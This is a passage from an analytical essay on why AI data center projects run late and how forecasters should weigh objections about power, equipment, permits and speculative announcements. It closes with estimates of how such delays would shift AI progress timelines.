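The size of the shortfall depends heavily on how many doubtful projects a firm counts in the promised total. Gigawatt figures are more useful to a forecaster than percentages.

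Even for 2025, estimates of new data center capacity vary widely. In *The AI Industry Is Lying To You*, Zitron collected several counts from property firms. CBRE found that occupied, revenue-earning IT power grew by 2.5 GW in the main American markets. Avison Young's quarterly figures add up to 5.4 GW, but they include buildings that tenants had only leased. Sightline counted nearly 6 GW worldwide, and SynMax counted about 11 GW in the United States alone. Sightline's figure is low, perhaps partly because its database leaves out projects that were announced before 2024 and finished in 2025.

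For 2026 there are only partial counts, but they suggest that builders have done better than Sightline's 5 GW would imply. On Epoch AI's estimates, and counting only the six Abilene buildings that Oracle has confirmed, three campuses added this much facility power during the year:

Colossus 2: (1,246 − 239) × 1.2 = 1,208 MW

New Carlisle: (1,037 − 626) × 1.2 = 493 MW

Abilene: 882 − 294 = 588 MW

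The total is about 2.3 GW, nearly half of the capacity Sightline had found under construction worldwide for 2026. S&P Global's forecasts imply that data centers' demand for grid power in Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Iowa and Indiana will grow by a combined total of more than 8 GW in 2026. Some of that growth could come from older sites filling up.

Demand has kept pace with construction. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports that capacity in the main American markets reached 10.9 GW in the first half of the year, with only 1.4% vacant. *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (Cawley, 2026) reports that in late November AI data centers were taking up new capacity as soon as it was ready.

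Epoch AI's figures suggest that AI data center capacity worldwide grew from about 30 GW at the end of 2025 to about 44 GW in late November 2026. The later figure is too uncertain to be conclusive on its own, but together with the other counts it makes Sightline's range of 8 to 11 GW look low for the whole industry. The 140 projects in Sightline's sample could still be as late as it predicted, because projects outside the sample also add to the total. The gigawatt sites were also late, typically by about four months, but still supplied much of the year's growth.

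### Faster construction and later openings

SynMax's April report also found that the median time from a project's first structure to operation was about five months shorter than in its earlier data, which seems to contradict the delays. SynMax studied 138 American projects due in 2025, totaling 9 GW, or 82% of the capacity it estimates the country added that year. It used weekly images to date each project's land clearing, first structure and completion. Large campuses finished as quickly as smaller sites and sometimes faster, which SynMax attributes partly to standard designs and prefabricated parts.

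The five-month median may be slightly too low. SynMax excluded extreme delays from it, although it also excluded Meta's tents, which opened in record time. If most of the 138 projects actually opened in 2025, as the 82% suggests, the sample also favors quick builds, because many projects start during a boom and only the fastest of the recent ones have finished.

Faster construction can still coincide with widespread delays, because an opening date also depends on when work starts. Suppose a developer plans to clear land in January 2025 and open 23 months later, in December 2026. The start slips by a year, but construction takes only 18 months, the median time from land clearing to completion in Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying*. The data center then opens in July 2027, seven months late, even though construction took five months less than planned.

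The two findings also cover different groups of projects. Nearly 600 projects had at some point been announced as opening in 2026, but by April SynMax thought only about 200 were likely to open that year. Many of the other 400 had not started construction. A project that never breaks ground has no build time, so its delay can't affect the median.

A shortage of power can make the median build time look better. Developers who can't get power tend to wait or give up before they clear any land. Those who do start have usually secured workers, equipment and financing, which Business Report gives as the reason started projects are more likely to finish. Shorter build times are therefore weak evidence that power has become easier to get.

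The gap between announced and started projects is also large for 2027. IIR Energy expected about 37 GW to open that year, but as of August 4, 2026, developers had not begun clearing land for about 20 GW of it. A site cleared in August and built in 18 months would open in February 2028. SynMax expects completions in 2027 to reach only the low 20s of gigawatts. That would fall far short of the announced schedule, but it would be about twice what SynMax thinks the country added in 2025.

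### Who counted the announcements

Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis argue that many of the projects in the headlines were never going to open in 2026. The developer of one 5 GW campus, Data City, promised to open 300 MW that year. Satellite images show no work there, and the developer's website has little besides a contact button. In June 2025, APR Energy announced a 400 MW campus with a first phase due in early 2026, while it was still looking for customers and partners.

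SemiAnalysis had expected such projects in 2028 or later, so its forecast hardly changed when they failed to appear. Over six months, its estimate of what the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by about 1%, and its estimate for leased data centers changed by less than 5%.

Knuhtsen and colleagues also think Sightline missed most of the construction. By their count, the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under way. MSCI's *The data center boom* (2025) puts the worldwide total at over 47 GW in December 2025, but that includes sites due after 2026. Zitron overlooked this difference in dates and took Sightline's 5 GW for all the data center construction in the world. Sightline's figures show another 6.3 GW under construction in the United States for 2027.

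The evidence for SemiAnalysis's own forecast is weaker. A forecast can stay the same for six months and still be wrong, and SemiAnalysis sells this one. It also claims to have correctly predicted that the cloud company CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power at the end of 2026. But it made that claim in June, six months before the date, when the prediction could only be checked against CoreWeave's own guidance.

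The argument about announcements doesn't depend on that forecast, and it fits SynMax's findings. Both firms expect many announced projects to be late and most started ones to finish. A forecaster who had taken the announcements at face value should have cut the estimate for 2026 sharply, and by much more than one who had counted only projects with land, permits and a source of power.

### Amsterdam, Virginia and New Mexico

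Some projects stall because they can't get connected to the grid. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a review of how AI data centers connect to power grids, compares the lead time from planning to connection in several regions.

| Region | Wider grid | Operating | Planned | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | Continental Europe | 850 MW | 250 MW | 10 years |
| Frankfurt | Continental Europe | 800 MW | 1,228 MW | 7 years |
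| Virginia | Eastern United States | 11,300 MW | 37,500 MW | 7 years |
| Atlanta | Eastern United States | 1,800 MW | 10,000 MW | 5 years |
| Dallas | Texas | 1,800 MW | 10,000 MW | 2.5 years |

Amsterdam has paused new data center projects because its grid can't take on large new loads. Since January 2026, Dutch grid operators have ranked requests by social importance, with housing, hospitals, schools and national defense among the priorities. A data center developer can't move up the queue by being ready sooner, and offering more money is unlikely to help, so the obvious alternative is to build elsewhere. Only 250 MW was planned in Amsterdam, so the pause hardly affects a forecast of world capacity, but it matters a great deal to a company that needs computers close to its Dutch customers.

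Virginia is a bigger problem for forecasters, because developers plan to add more than three times the capacity it already has. Some construction seems to be going elsewhere. Vincent reports that Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia in data center construction in the first half of 2026. Atlanta's shorter wait for power is a likely reason, though land prices and taxes may also have contributed.

At Project Jupiter, Stargate's campus in New Mexico, Oracle planned to generate power on site but had to wait for gas. Knuhtsen and colleagues trace the delay through public filings. The original plan was for two gas plants, each emitting just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which stricter permit rules apply. State officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In April 2026 the project switched to fuel cells, which pollute far less but need the same new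 pipeline.

After the state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, federal regulators opened a full review in May and asked for routes around it. The pipeline company replied in sworn filings that no workable route existed. The contract had called for gas by August 15, 2026. On June 10 Oracle still told investors that the campus would be delivered in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis expects its first power in 2029. Turbines were hard to get when the project began, but by the spring its main problem was getting permission to build the pipeline.

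### Why the wait is local

Lead times differ by three years between Amsterdam and Frankfurt, which share a continental grid, and by two years between Virginia and Atlanta, which also share a grid. Song and colleagues describe the test that grid operators usually apply, which explains these differences. An operator starts with the most power that the lines and substations can carry without overheating, subtracts what it has already allocated, and compares the rest with the new customer's maximum demand at the yearly peak.

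Suppose a substation can carry 500 MW and the operator has already allocated 420 MW. The operator can't approve a 200 MW data center until it adds lines or transformers, even if the substation is half idle for most of the year and there are unused power plants in the next county. Those upgrades typically take 5 to 10 years, while a data center takes 18 to 36 months to build, so some developers finish a building and then can't connect it.

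When power is short in one place, it is often available elsewhere or at other times. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) reports that 42% of the capacity on the main Texas grid went unused for half of 2024. It also estimates that congestion and similar inefficiencies cost Americans $11.5 billion in 2023. When lines are congested, they can't bring in cheaper power from elsewhere, so operators have to run expensive local plants.

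Speculative requests make the wait longer. In October 2025, data centers with a total of 143.5 GW were asking to connect to the Texas grid. Six months later the operator was assessing over 410 GW of large loads, 87% of it from data centers:

410 GW × 0.87 = 357 GW

Record demand on that grid is about 86 GW. Many operators have handled connection requests in the order they arrive, so a serious project can wait behind several that nobody will build. When one of those drops out, engineers may have to repeat the studies for the projects behind it. Operators in Britain, Germany and Texas now prioritize projects that are ready to build, which can shorten the queue without new equipment.

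Some of the shortage is regional, however, and new local lines won't help if the whole region is short of power at its peak. An article in Works in Progress reports that PJM could not buy enough future generating capacity in 2025, and that the Texas grid operator expects a shortfall in the summer of 2028. The article nevertheless argues that America has enough electricity for its data centers and only struggles to deliver it.

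Works in Progress gives a median wait of 55 months for 2023, and PwC's *The full-stack data center orchestrator* gives 61 months for 2025. Both figures come from the separate queue for power plants, so neither measures how long data centers wait.

### Separating the causes

Power equipment is the clearest physical shortage. Large transformers take a long time to arrive, as does electrical equipment in general, for which PwC gives a wait of about three years. One transformer component alone now takes three to five years, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. The biggest developers avoid some of the wait by ordering before they finish designing the site and paying deposits to hold their place.

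Late equipment often explains only part of a delay. At a New Jersey data center for the cloud company Nebius, the developer DataOne promised the first 50 MW in four months and took 10 or 11. Late deliveries accounted for two of the extra six or seven months, and installing cooling and electrical systems took up most of the rest. Core Scientific blamed the delay at a campus in Denton, Texas, on permits, weather, construction and a redesign for new Nvidia chips. SemiAnalysis suspects that an exploding transformer also contributed.

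Labor is another bottleneck. Construction executives told the Financial Times that sites lacked specialist workers such as electricians and pipe fitters. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026) reports that nearly one in five American electricians is 55 or older, so the shortage may last.

MEED also reports that a $1 billion data center in Kenya was delayed when talks over the government's payment guarantees broke down in May 2026. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 planned to power it with geothermal energy.

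Local opposition is growing, but the sources disagree about how much capacity it has stopped. Construction Owners cites research by Baird, which counted 25 canceled projects in 2025, up from six in 2024. Wang considers opposition a major reason projects drop out. Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that most of the canceled projects had no equipment on order and were not scheduled for 2026. Maine's governor vetoed the most publicized ban in April, and the state had less than 5 MW planned.

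Speculative announcements probably account for the largest share of the missing capacity. Fortune (2026) cites Wood Mackenzie, an energy research firm, which found that developers were working on only a third of the projects in a 241 GW pipeline. It expects that many of the rest will never be built. Latitude Media reports a finding by BNEF, another energy research firm, that first-time developers sponsor most new projects, which makes delays more likely. GlobalData's figures, reported by MEED, are weaker evidence. They show that by June, 90% of the projects announced in 2025 had not reached construction, but a data center usually takes two to three years to permit, power and build, so most weren't late yet.

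None of these sources divides the missing gigawatts by cause, and the causes overlap. Business Report calls access to electricity the biggest obstacle, because developers are still looking for power for about 600 GW of proposed American projects and only 183 GW have signed agreements with utilities. But the 600 GW may include projects that also lack a tenant and money, so the figure doesn't show that power is the main obstacle.

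In Texas, speculative data center requests can be roughly separated from the rest. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider 311 GW of the requests there to be phantom demand. If they are right, a power shortage could be delaying at most the other 46 GW, or about 13% of the requests. That is still more than half of the grid's record demand, so Texas would have trouble supplying it even if every speculative developer withdrew.

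## What separates the objections that failed from those that held

The table lists sixteen objections from the seven cases. Slippage is measured against the builder's promise or the earlier forecast, where there was one.

| Objection | Date | Quantity named | Outcome | Slippage | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's first cluster would take two years (unnamed source) | early 2024 | 24 months | Chips in place after about 4 months, full grid supply after 12 | none | Deadline refuted |
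| Colossus 1 lacked power (Dylan Patel) | July 2024 | 32,000 of 100,000 GPUs | Power for most of them by September | under 2 months | Route confirmed, deadline refuted |
| The Memphis grid might not support xAI's expansion (McGowen) | January 2025 | a million GPUs | No utility power at Colossus 2 in May 2026 | – | Route confirmed |
| Colossus 2 was not yet at a gigawatt (Epoch AI) | January 2026 | 1 GW in May | 1 GW by mid-June | 4–5 months | Deadline confirmed |
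| Nobody would ever build a gigawatt site (Zitron) | October 2025 | 1 GW | At least two sites above 1 GW | – | Impossibility refuted |
| Abilene would lack power until 2027 (Zitron) | October 2025 | 550 MW until then | Probably complete in November 2026 | 4–5 months | Deadline confirmed for mid-2026, refuted for 2027 |
| No 100 GW cluster by mid-2030 (Hossenfelder) | June 2024 | 100 GW | Open, far above the trend | – | Deadline likely to hold |
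| 5 GW data centers are not feasible (Dominguez) | September 2024 | 5 GW | Open, largest site planned for 2028 is 2.7 GW | – | Impossibility untested |
| New gas turbines take too long (Crosier and colleagues) | 2026 | 5–7 years | Long queue for large turbines, about 2 years for small ones | 10 months at Prometheus | Route confirmed |
| Chip packaging was too scarce (TSMC) | July 2023 | shortage until late 2024 | Still scarce in September 2026, but capacity up sevenfold | over 18 months | Shortage confirmed, slow growth refuted |
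| Scarce memory would delay data centers (Reuters' sources) | late 2025 | none | Prices up over 300%, AI construction still growing | none visible | Cost confirmed, deadline unconfirmed |
| Huawei could not catch Nvidia (CFR) | 2025 | under half of Nvidia's output in 2027 | About 1/25 in 2026 | – | Route confirmed |
| Many projects due in 2026 would be late (Sightline) | February 2026 | 30–50% of 16 GW | Year not over | into 2027 or later | Deadline likely to hold |
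| Many American projects would be late (SynMax) | April 2026 | almost 40% | Year not over | over 3 months | Deadline open |
| Project Jupiter had no gas pipeline (Knuhtsen and colleagues) | June 2026 | first power in 2029 | State refused the route | about 2 years (forecast) | Route confirmed, deadline open |
| Grid connections take too long (Song and colleagues) | 2026 | up to 10 years | Some developers build elsewhere | – | Route confirmed |

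All the route claims held except Zitron's forecast for the large substation at Abilene, which was wrong by over a year. Deadline claims had mixed results, and the only impossibility claim tested so far was wrong. But the sample is small, and xAI accounts for four of the sixteen rows, so even a rule that fits every row could be a coincidence.

### One builder or a whole sector

xAI beat several predictions about its own sites, while long lists of other companies' projects slipped. One explanation is that critics go wrong when they bet against a single determined builder and do better when they bet against a sector.

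The broadest evidence about the sector comes from *The Great AI Infrastructure Buildout* (Ansar, Lezak and Wolf, 2026), a white paper by Oxford's Smith School and the broker Marex. It compares expected with delivered capacity in four sets of market figures, mostly for 2024, and finds that builders delivered 38 to 70% of what was expected. Some of these shares are too low. The 52% for Europe's main markets compares nine months of deliveries with a full-year forecast, and at the same pace the full-year share would be 70%. The 38% for Asia-Pacific spreads 25 GW of projected growth evenly over six years, although a growing market adds less in its early years. If capacity grows from 32 to 57 GW at a steady percentage rate, the first year adds 3.2 GW, and the 1.6 GW delivered is half of that. The sector did fall short in 2024, but probably by less than the white paper suggests.

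Several cases fit this explanation badly. Meta's Prometheus and Oracle's Project Jupiter are both late, even though both companies are rich and determined. Forecasts for the sector have also been too pessimistic, since Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for all American AI data centers in 2030 may already be out of date.

Part of the difference is a matter of logic. "Nobody can do this" is false if one company succeeds, while "most of them will be late" is still true. Suppose 20 companies each have an independent 10% chance of building at record speed:

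Chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − 0.9^20 = 88%

On average, 18 of the 20 will still fail, so a critic who was wrong about Colossus can still be right about the sector, even if xAI is not special.

### Price, law and place

Whether a builder could buy a workaround explains more of the outcomes in the table. xAI rented generators, and AI companies outbid phone makers for memory. Transformers are scarce too, but Knuhtsen and colleagues report that Chinese manufacturers are quietly making up some of the shortfall and that xAI probably uses their equipment.

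The explanation works less well for a whole sector, because one company's workaround can worsen the shortage for others. xAI took up two thirds of its main supplier's turbine orders. Knuhtsen and colleagues add that buyers of on-site power equipment now commonly pay 10 to 15% up front to hold a place in the queue, which shuts out developers with less capital. Companies also need enough money to keep paying more. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, though its August study of Anthropic found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

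Money did not help at Project Jupiter, because turbines and fuel cells needed the same pipeline. It is unclear why Meta didn't use rented turbines for its idle tents at Prometheus, since it could presumably have afforded them.

Legal limits held better than physical ones, most clearly for chips in China. The exception is xAI's turbines, which ran for months without air permits at both Memphis sites. Timing may explain the difference, because an export ban or a refused right of way keeps the builder from getting the input, while a pollution lawsuit comes after the turbines are running.

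Local limits can last for years without much effect on the total built worldwide. Ansar and colleagues cite Singapore's moratorium on new data centers from 2019 to 2022, a halt in Dublin from 2021 to 2025, and parts of west London that may get no large new connections until 2035. Singapore still controls permits closely. In November 2026, the largest site outside the United States on Epoch AI's list was in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, across the strait from Singapore, with 473 MW of IT power. Some of the construction Singapore turned away probably went there.

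### Time and growth

The table shows little sign that short-range objections held up better than long-range ones, even though builders have more options over several years than over a few months. Patel's count was out of date within five weeks, while the claims about Huawei and the 100 GW cluster cover years and look sound.

The time horizon matters mainly relative to the lead time of the quickest alternative. That lead time was weeks for xAI's generators but is several years for China's own advanced lithography machines. Abilene fits this pattern less well, because a lack of power probably didn't cause its delay in mid-2026.

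Critics also go wrong by counting what exists and ignoring how fast it is growing. Ansar and colleagues set 6.4 GW under construction in the main American markets at the end of 2024 against more than 100 GW of data center demand announced for the years to 2035, and call the 6.4 GW a sliver of what is needed. But construction sites turn over. If each takes 18 months:

6.4 GW ÷ 1.5 years × 11 years = 47 GW

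That is almost half of the 100 GW, even if the pace of construction never rises.

Counts of current capacity also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* shows that its database listed Abilene at 421 MW of IT power until October 28, 2026, although Oracle had reported 618 MW in September. Four days later the entry rose to 824 MW, so a critic who checked it on October 27 would have found about half the capacity listed on November 1.

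Extrapolating growth can be just as misleading. Epoch AI's forecasts for the first five gigawatt sites accounted for the construction under way, but all five predicted dates were too early. At Prometheus, a count of working gas plants in August 2026 would have been a good guide for half of the northern tents, because the plant meant to supply them was still two years away.

A narrower rule fits the table better than any of these explanations alone. An objection about a missing input predicts a long delay when every alternative needs the same input or would arrive after the date in question. This was true of the pipeline at Project Jupiter and of Huawei's chips, but not of the substation at Colossus 1. The rule explains little about Sightline's late projects, many of which had no tenant or equipment on order and would have been late even with plenty of power. It is also easier to apply in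 hindsight, since few people in July 2024 knew how many generators xAI could find.

### How many fast builders for each slow one

People remember Colossus 1 because it was extreme, and some accounts exaggerate how fast it was built. CRE Daily's *Colossus 2 Becomes Fastest Growing AI Data Center In The World* describes a 300 MW facility built in 122 days, but the first 100,000 chips needed less than 200 MW, even with cooling, and the site took about ten months to pass 300 MW.

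Reports of failure can also become exaggerated as they are repeated. In their April 2026 white paper, Ansar and colleagues list Stargate under "outright cancellations," citing a mid-2025 report that it had shrunk to a plan for one small data center. When the paper came out, Stargate had seven American sites and two buildings running at Abilene.

A fair count needs a list of sites made before the results were known. The closest thing is Epoch AI's November 2025 list of five sites it expected to reach a gigawatt in 2026. The result depends heavily on what counts as late.

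| Rule | On time | Late |
|---|---|---|
| By the forecast month | 0 | 5 |
| Within three months of it (SynMax's tolerance) | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 |
| By the end of 2026 (Sightline's rule) | 3 | 2 |

The last row counts Abilene's probable November date as on time. By that rule, 40% of the sites were late, in the middle of Sightline's range of 30 to 50%. That range implies 1 to 2.3 on-time projects for each late one. These comparisons are rough because the months were Epoch AI's forecasts rather than the companies' promises, and one of the five misses was mostly an error about the site's size.

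Builders as fast as xAI are much rarer than ones that finish on time. Of the five sites, only Colossus 2 reached a gigawatt in less than two years, and even one in five overstates the share of fast builders, because Epoch AI chose sites that were already close to a gigawatt. A project can also be built quickly and still be late. Nebius had promised 100 MW in New Jersey by the end of 2025 and had only about 25 MW running by then, yet Knuhtsen and colleagues consider the first phase very fast by the industry's standards.

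Most projects are hard to track from the start. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* lists Stargate, Amazon, Meta and Vantage among those that do not share their timelines. Epoch AI finds sites largely through announcements, news and social media, which favors projects that attract attention. Failed projects often end without public notice. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, developers increasingly withdraw a proposal before a local vote and try elsewhere, so that opponents have no public rejection to cite.

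Lists of announcements, by contrast, can exaggerate failures. The Cloudburst campus in Texas planned to open 50 MW in 2026, but Knuhtsen and colleagues found public estimates that all 1.2 GW would open that year. If the 2026 opening slipped, an analyst using those estimates would count 24 times too much capacity as delayed.

News coverage is also selective. On the day Sightline published its range of 30 to 50% for delayed projects, *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) led with about a third, while Axios led with as many as half. Two months later, Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026) presented the delays as a finding of the new white paper, but the white paper's figure of one half comes from Sightline and so adds no independent evidence.

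### The 1999 claim about coal and computers

Predictions of a shortage can also fail because the demand never arrives. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (1999) reprints a Forbes article from that May, "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming," in which Peter Huber and Mark Mills projected that half of the American electric grid would be powering the digital economy within a decade. The Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of a coal industry association, sponsored part of the research, and Mills was its science adviser.

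The claim often appears with a later date. *Sorry, Wrong Number* (Koomey, Calwell and colleagues, 2002) quotes an electricity industry magazine from 2000 that put the share at up to 50% by 2020. *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (Lovins, 2025) also uses 2020.

The projection started from the wrong figure for existing demand, though anyone who believed the projection had good reason to expect a power shortage. Mills assumed that a typical PC and its accessories drew 1,000 watts, while Koomey and colleagues put the figure at about 200. Mills estimated that computers and related equipment used 13% of American electricity. In *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'*, Koomey (2000) calculated about 3%, including the electricity used to make the equipment. He also noted that growth in electricity sales had slowed since 1995, just as Internet use took off.

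The projection also failed a simple consistency check. Koomey and colleagues took the government's forecast for total electricity use in 2010 and assigned half of it to computers. All other uses of electricity would then have had to shrink by about a third in 11 years, while the number of households rose by 12% and industrial output by 32%.

Data centers used about 2% of American electricity by 2010, according to Trellis' *Jonathan Koomey*, and Lovins gives 4.5% for 2024. These figures leave out home and office computers, but the total was still far below half. Lovins writes that investors lost money on hundreds of unneeded power plants. Lovins had been arguing with Mills since 1999, and the article was probably just one of several influences on investors. But Koomey and colleagues found five investment bank reports that repeated its numbers with little or no sign that anyone disputed them.

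Mills (2025) returned to the subject in *Testimony of Mark P. Mills*, telling Congress that credible forecasts showed new data centers needing 70 to 130 GW more capacity within about five years than grid planners had expected. A month later, Lovins warned of another bubble. This time, much of the demand has already arrived. Lovins estimated that AI used an average of about 3.3 GW worldwide in 2023. In late November 2026, the 99 sites that Epoch AI covers had 20.4 GW of facility power and would draw an average of 12 to 16 GW at 60 to 80% use.

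Demand for power could still fall short of forecasts in two ways. Chips could need less power than expected, a possibility Leopold Aschenbrenner did not allow for when he assumed a fixed one kilowatt per H100-equivalent. The predicted shortage would then ease, and the computing capacity would still arrive. Alternatively, customers could stop paying for so much computing. That would also ease the shortage, but the build-out would fall short of the forecast. Critics who predicted that a power shortage would delay it would have been right about the delay, even though weak demand was the cause.

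## How far a constraint audit should move a forecast

A constraint audit that finds a shortage gives some reason to expect a delay. The likelihood ratio measures how much:

Odds of a miss after the audit = odds before × likelihood ratio

Critics of nearly every large site say its region is short of power. Suppose they say this about 90% of the projects that will miss their dates and 60% of those that will meet them. If a project seemed equally likely to meet or miss its date, the complaint multiplies the odds of a miss by 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. The odds rise from even to 3 to 2, or a 60% chance of a miss.

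Suppose a satellite image taken three months before the date shows that cooling equipment is missing. If the equipment is missing at that point in 70% of the projects that will be late and 10% of those that will be on time, the likelihood ratio is 7, and the chance of a miss rises to about 88%. These numbers and the others in the table are illustrative. The table's last column starts from 40%, the middle of Sightline's range for late capacity in 2026.

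| Evidence | Probability if the project will miss | Probability if it will meet | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a miss, from 50% | Chance of a miss, from 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General objection | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% | 50% |
| No general objection | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 20% | 14% |
| Cooling missing | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 | 88% | 82% |
| Cooling missing, images sometimes misread | 0.66 | 0.18 | 3.7 | 79% | 71% |

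The general objection flags more late projects than the image does, but it is weak evidence of delay because it also flags most projects that finish on time. If critics object to nearly every project, a forecaster learns more from the absence of an objection than from an objection.

The last row covers the case where analysts misread one image in five, and a misread image appears to show missing equipment half the time, whether or not the project is late. These errors nearly halve the ratio, mostly by adding false alarms. Epoch AI once made such an error when it mistook the condensers at Microsoft's Wisconsin site for cooling towers.

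A forecaster can multiply ratios only when the pieces of evidence are independent. Currence's July estimate of late projects used the same figures as Sightline's from February. A forecaster who counted both as general objections would go from 50% to 69%, even though the second report should have changed nothing.

Even when a project is likely to miss its target date, the delay may be short. Colossus 2 lacked most of its cooling in January 2026 and still reached a gigawatt by mid-June.

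### From a real shortage to a late project

For a shortage to delay a project, the shortage has to be real, the builder must have no workaround at a bearable price, and the schedule must have no slack. Each probability below assumes that the earlier conditions hold:

Chance of a delay = P(shortage is real) × P(no workaround) × P(no slack)

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.16

An objection that is 90% likely to be right about the shortage is therefore only 16% likely to be right about the delay. If the audit proves beyond doubt that the shortage is real, the second figure rises only to 18%. If the audit shows instead that no workaround exists, it rises to 54%.

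A power shortage delays a data center only if the shortage is real, the developer can't work around it, and the schedule has no slack to absorb it. Doug McGowen's warning about the Memphis grid was right, but xAI worked around the problem by generating its own power in Mississippi. The schedule at Abilene may have had slack, because contractors were still fitting out the last four buildings and an earlier substation might not have opened them any sooner. At Project Jupiter, turbines and fuel cells needed the same pipeline, so switching between them would not get around a pipeline delay. Illustrative probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9 for the three conditions give a 77% chance of delay there.

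This method can also make an objection look weaker than it is. Adding steps always lowers the product, so someone who wants to dismiss an objection can keep adding them. And a project needs many inputs. If five of them each had an independent 16% chance of causing a delay, then:

Chance of at least one delay = 1 − 0.84⁵ = 58%

The true figure would probably be lower, because a well-funded builder is better able to solve all five problems. But a critic who is wrong about each shortage can still be right that the project will be late.

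### What a delay costs in computing capacity

If a whole trend runs late, the share of the forecast capacity that exists on a given date is:

Share = 2^(−delay ÷ doubling time)

The table applies this to the record for a single site, which doubles every 7 months, and to new computing capacity worldwide. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that new worldwide capacity has doubled every 9 months since 2024. The middle column shows the uncertainty in the single-site trend. When Epoch AI refitted that trend 1,000 times with random errors in the capacities and dates, 90% of the results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold growth a year.

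| Delay | Largest site (7 months) | Range for the largest site | New capacity worldwide (9 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 74% | 67–81% | 79% |
| 6 months | 55% | 44–66% | 63% |
| 12 months | 30% | 20–43% | 40% |

The formula overstates the effect of one late site, because another site may take the record instead. The record also grows in jumps, so a forecaster who checks it just before a jump can badly overestimate the delay. In mid-2026 Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when a QTS campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would reach 3.5 million H100-equivalents. If Colossus 2 grows as planned and still holds the record at the end of September 2027, the record will be at about 46% of Epoch AI's trend line, or eight months behind. If the Iowa campus then opens on schedule in mid-November, the record will be back to 77%, less than three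 months behind.

Slower growth sets capacity back more in the long run than a single delay does, because the lag keeps growing. A tenfold increase takes 23 months if capacity doubles every 7 months and 33 months if it doubles every 10. Each further tenfold increase adds another ten months to the lag.

### When a delay changes the story

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate what slower growth would do to AI progress. They use a measure called the time horizon, the length of software task that an AI agent can complete half the time, counted in hours of human work. In their model it depends on the computing used for training, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need computing. Since the time horizon and computing both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, the model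 implies that their growth rates are proportional:

Future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future computing growth ÷ past computing growth)

In the model used by Whitfill and colleagues, halving the growth rate of computing also halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete. Under OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, AI would succeed at month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. Requiring an 80% success rate lengthens the delay from four years to seven, because more of the necessary growth falls in the slow period. By the same formula, a three-month interruption followed by growth at the old rate would delay each later milestone by only about three months.

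The evidence for the model is limited to two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and the largest models improved a little less than the formula predicts. The model also rules out the possibility that AI researchers could speed up progress without more computing.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) allows for that possibility. As AI takes over more research tasks, human researchers concentrate on the rest and total output rises. At the midpoints of METR's ranges, research output is proportional to computing raised to the power of about 0.7. METR assumes that computing grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, so a one-year delay would leave:

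Computing: 1 ÷ 2.6 = 38% of plan

Research output: 0.38^0.7 = 51% of plan

This holds everything else constant. Research would slow for a time but not stop. METR's note forecasts superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it. Hitting a wall would mean that growth in computing and human labor slows around 2030, nobody finds a better architecture, and companies find no new way to turn resources into performance. A turbine shortage could cause only part of this.

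The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, has already made such an adjustment. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) assumes slower growth in computing and staff than the original scenario did, and this delayed one forecast milestone, an AI better than a company's best programmers, by about a year. One of the forecasters still expected essentially the same sequence of events, perhaps a year or two later.

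A delay that affects everyone thus mostly shifts the dates. A delay that affects only one side of a race can change who wins. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives the leading American project 15 to 20% of the world's computing and a single Chinese project 10%. If only the American project is delayed, its lead disappears after:

7 months × log₂(1.5 to 2) = 4 to 7 months

At the 9-month doubling time, closing the lead in that scenario takes 5 to 9 months. A delay as long as those at the first gigawatt sites could therefore remove the lead, if it applied to all of the American project's computing. The actual gap between single sites is much wider. Colossus 2 has about 18 times the capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus, and at a 7-month doubling time, a delay affecting only the American side would need to last more than two years to close the gap.

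American power shortages could also move construction abroad. Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025. It calls that lead fragile because limits on power and permits are tightening while Gulf states try to attract developers. If builders moved there, total capacity might hardly change, but a scenario in which the American government controls most of the computing would need rewriting.

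Delays could also scare off investors. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that growth in computing, hardware and energy can feasibly continue to 2030, and that a change in investor sentiment or in how societies coordinate AI development is a more credible cause of a break. A company that must show revenue before it can raise more money might not survive a year's delay, so a temporary shortage could end a build-out even if it had enough turbines on order to continue.

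### The case for discounting audits

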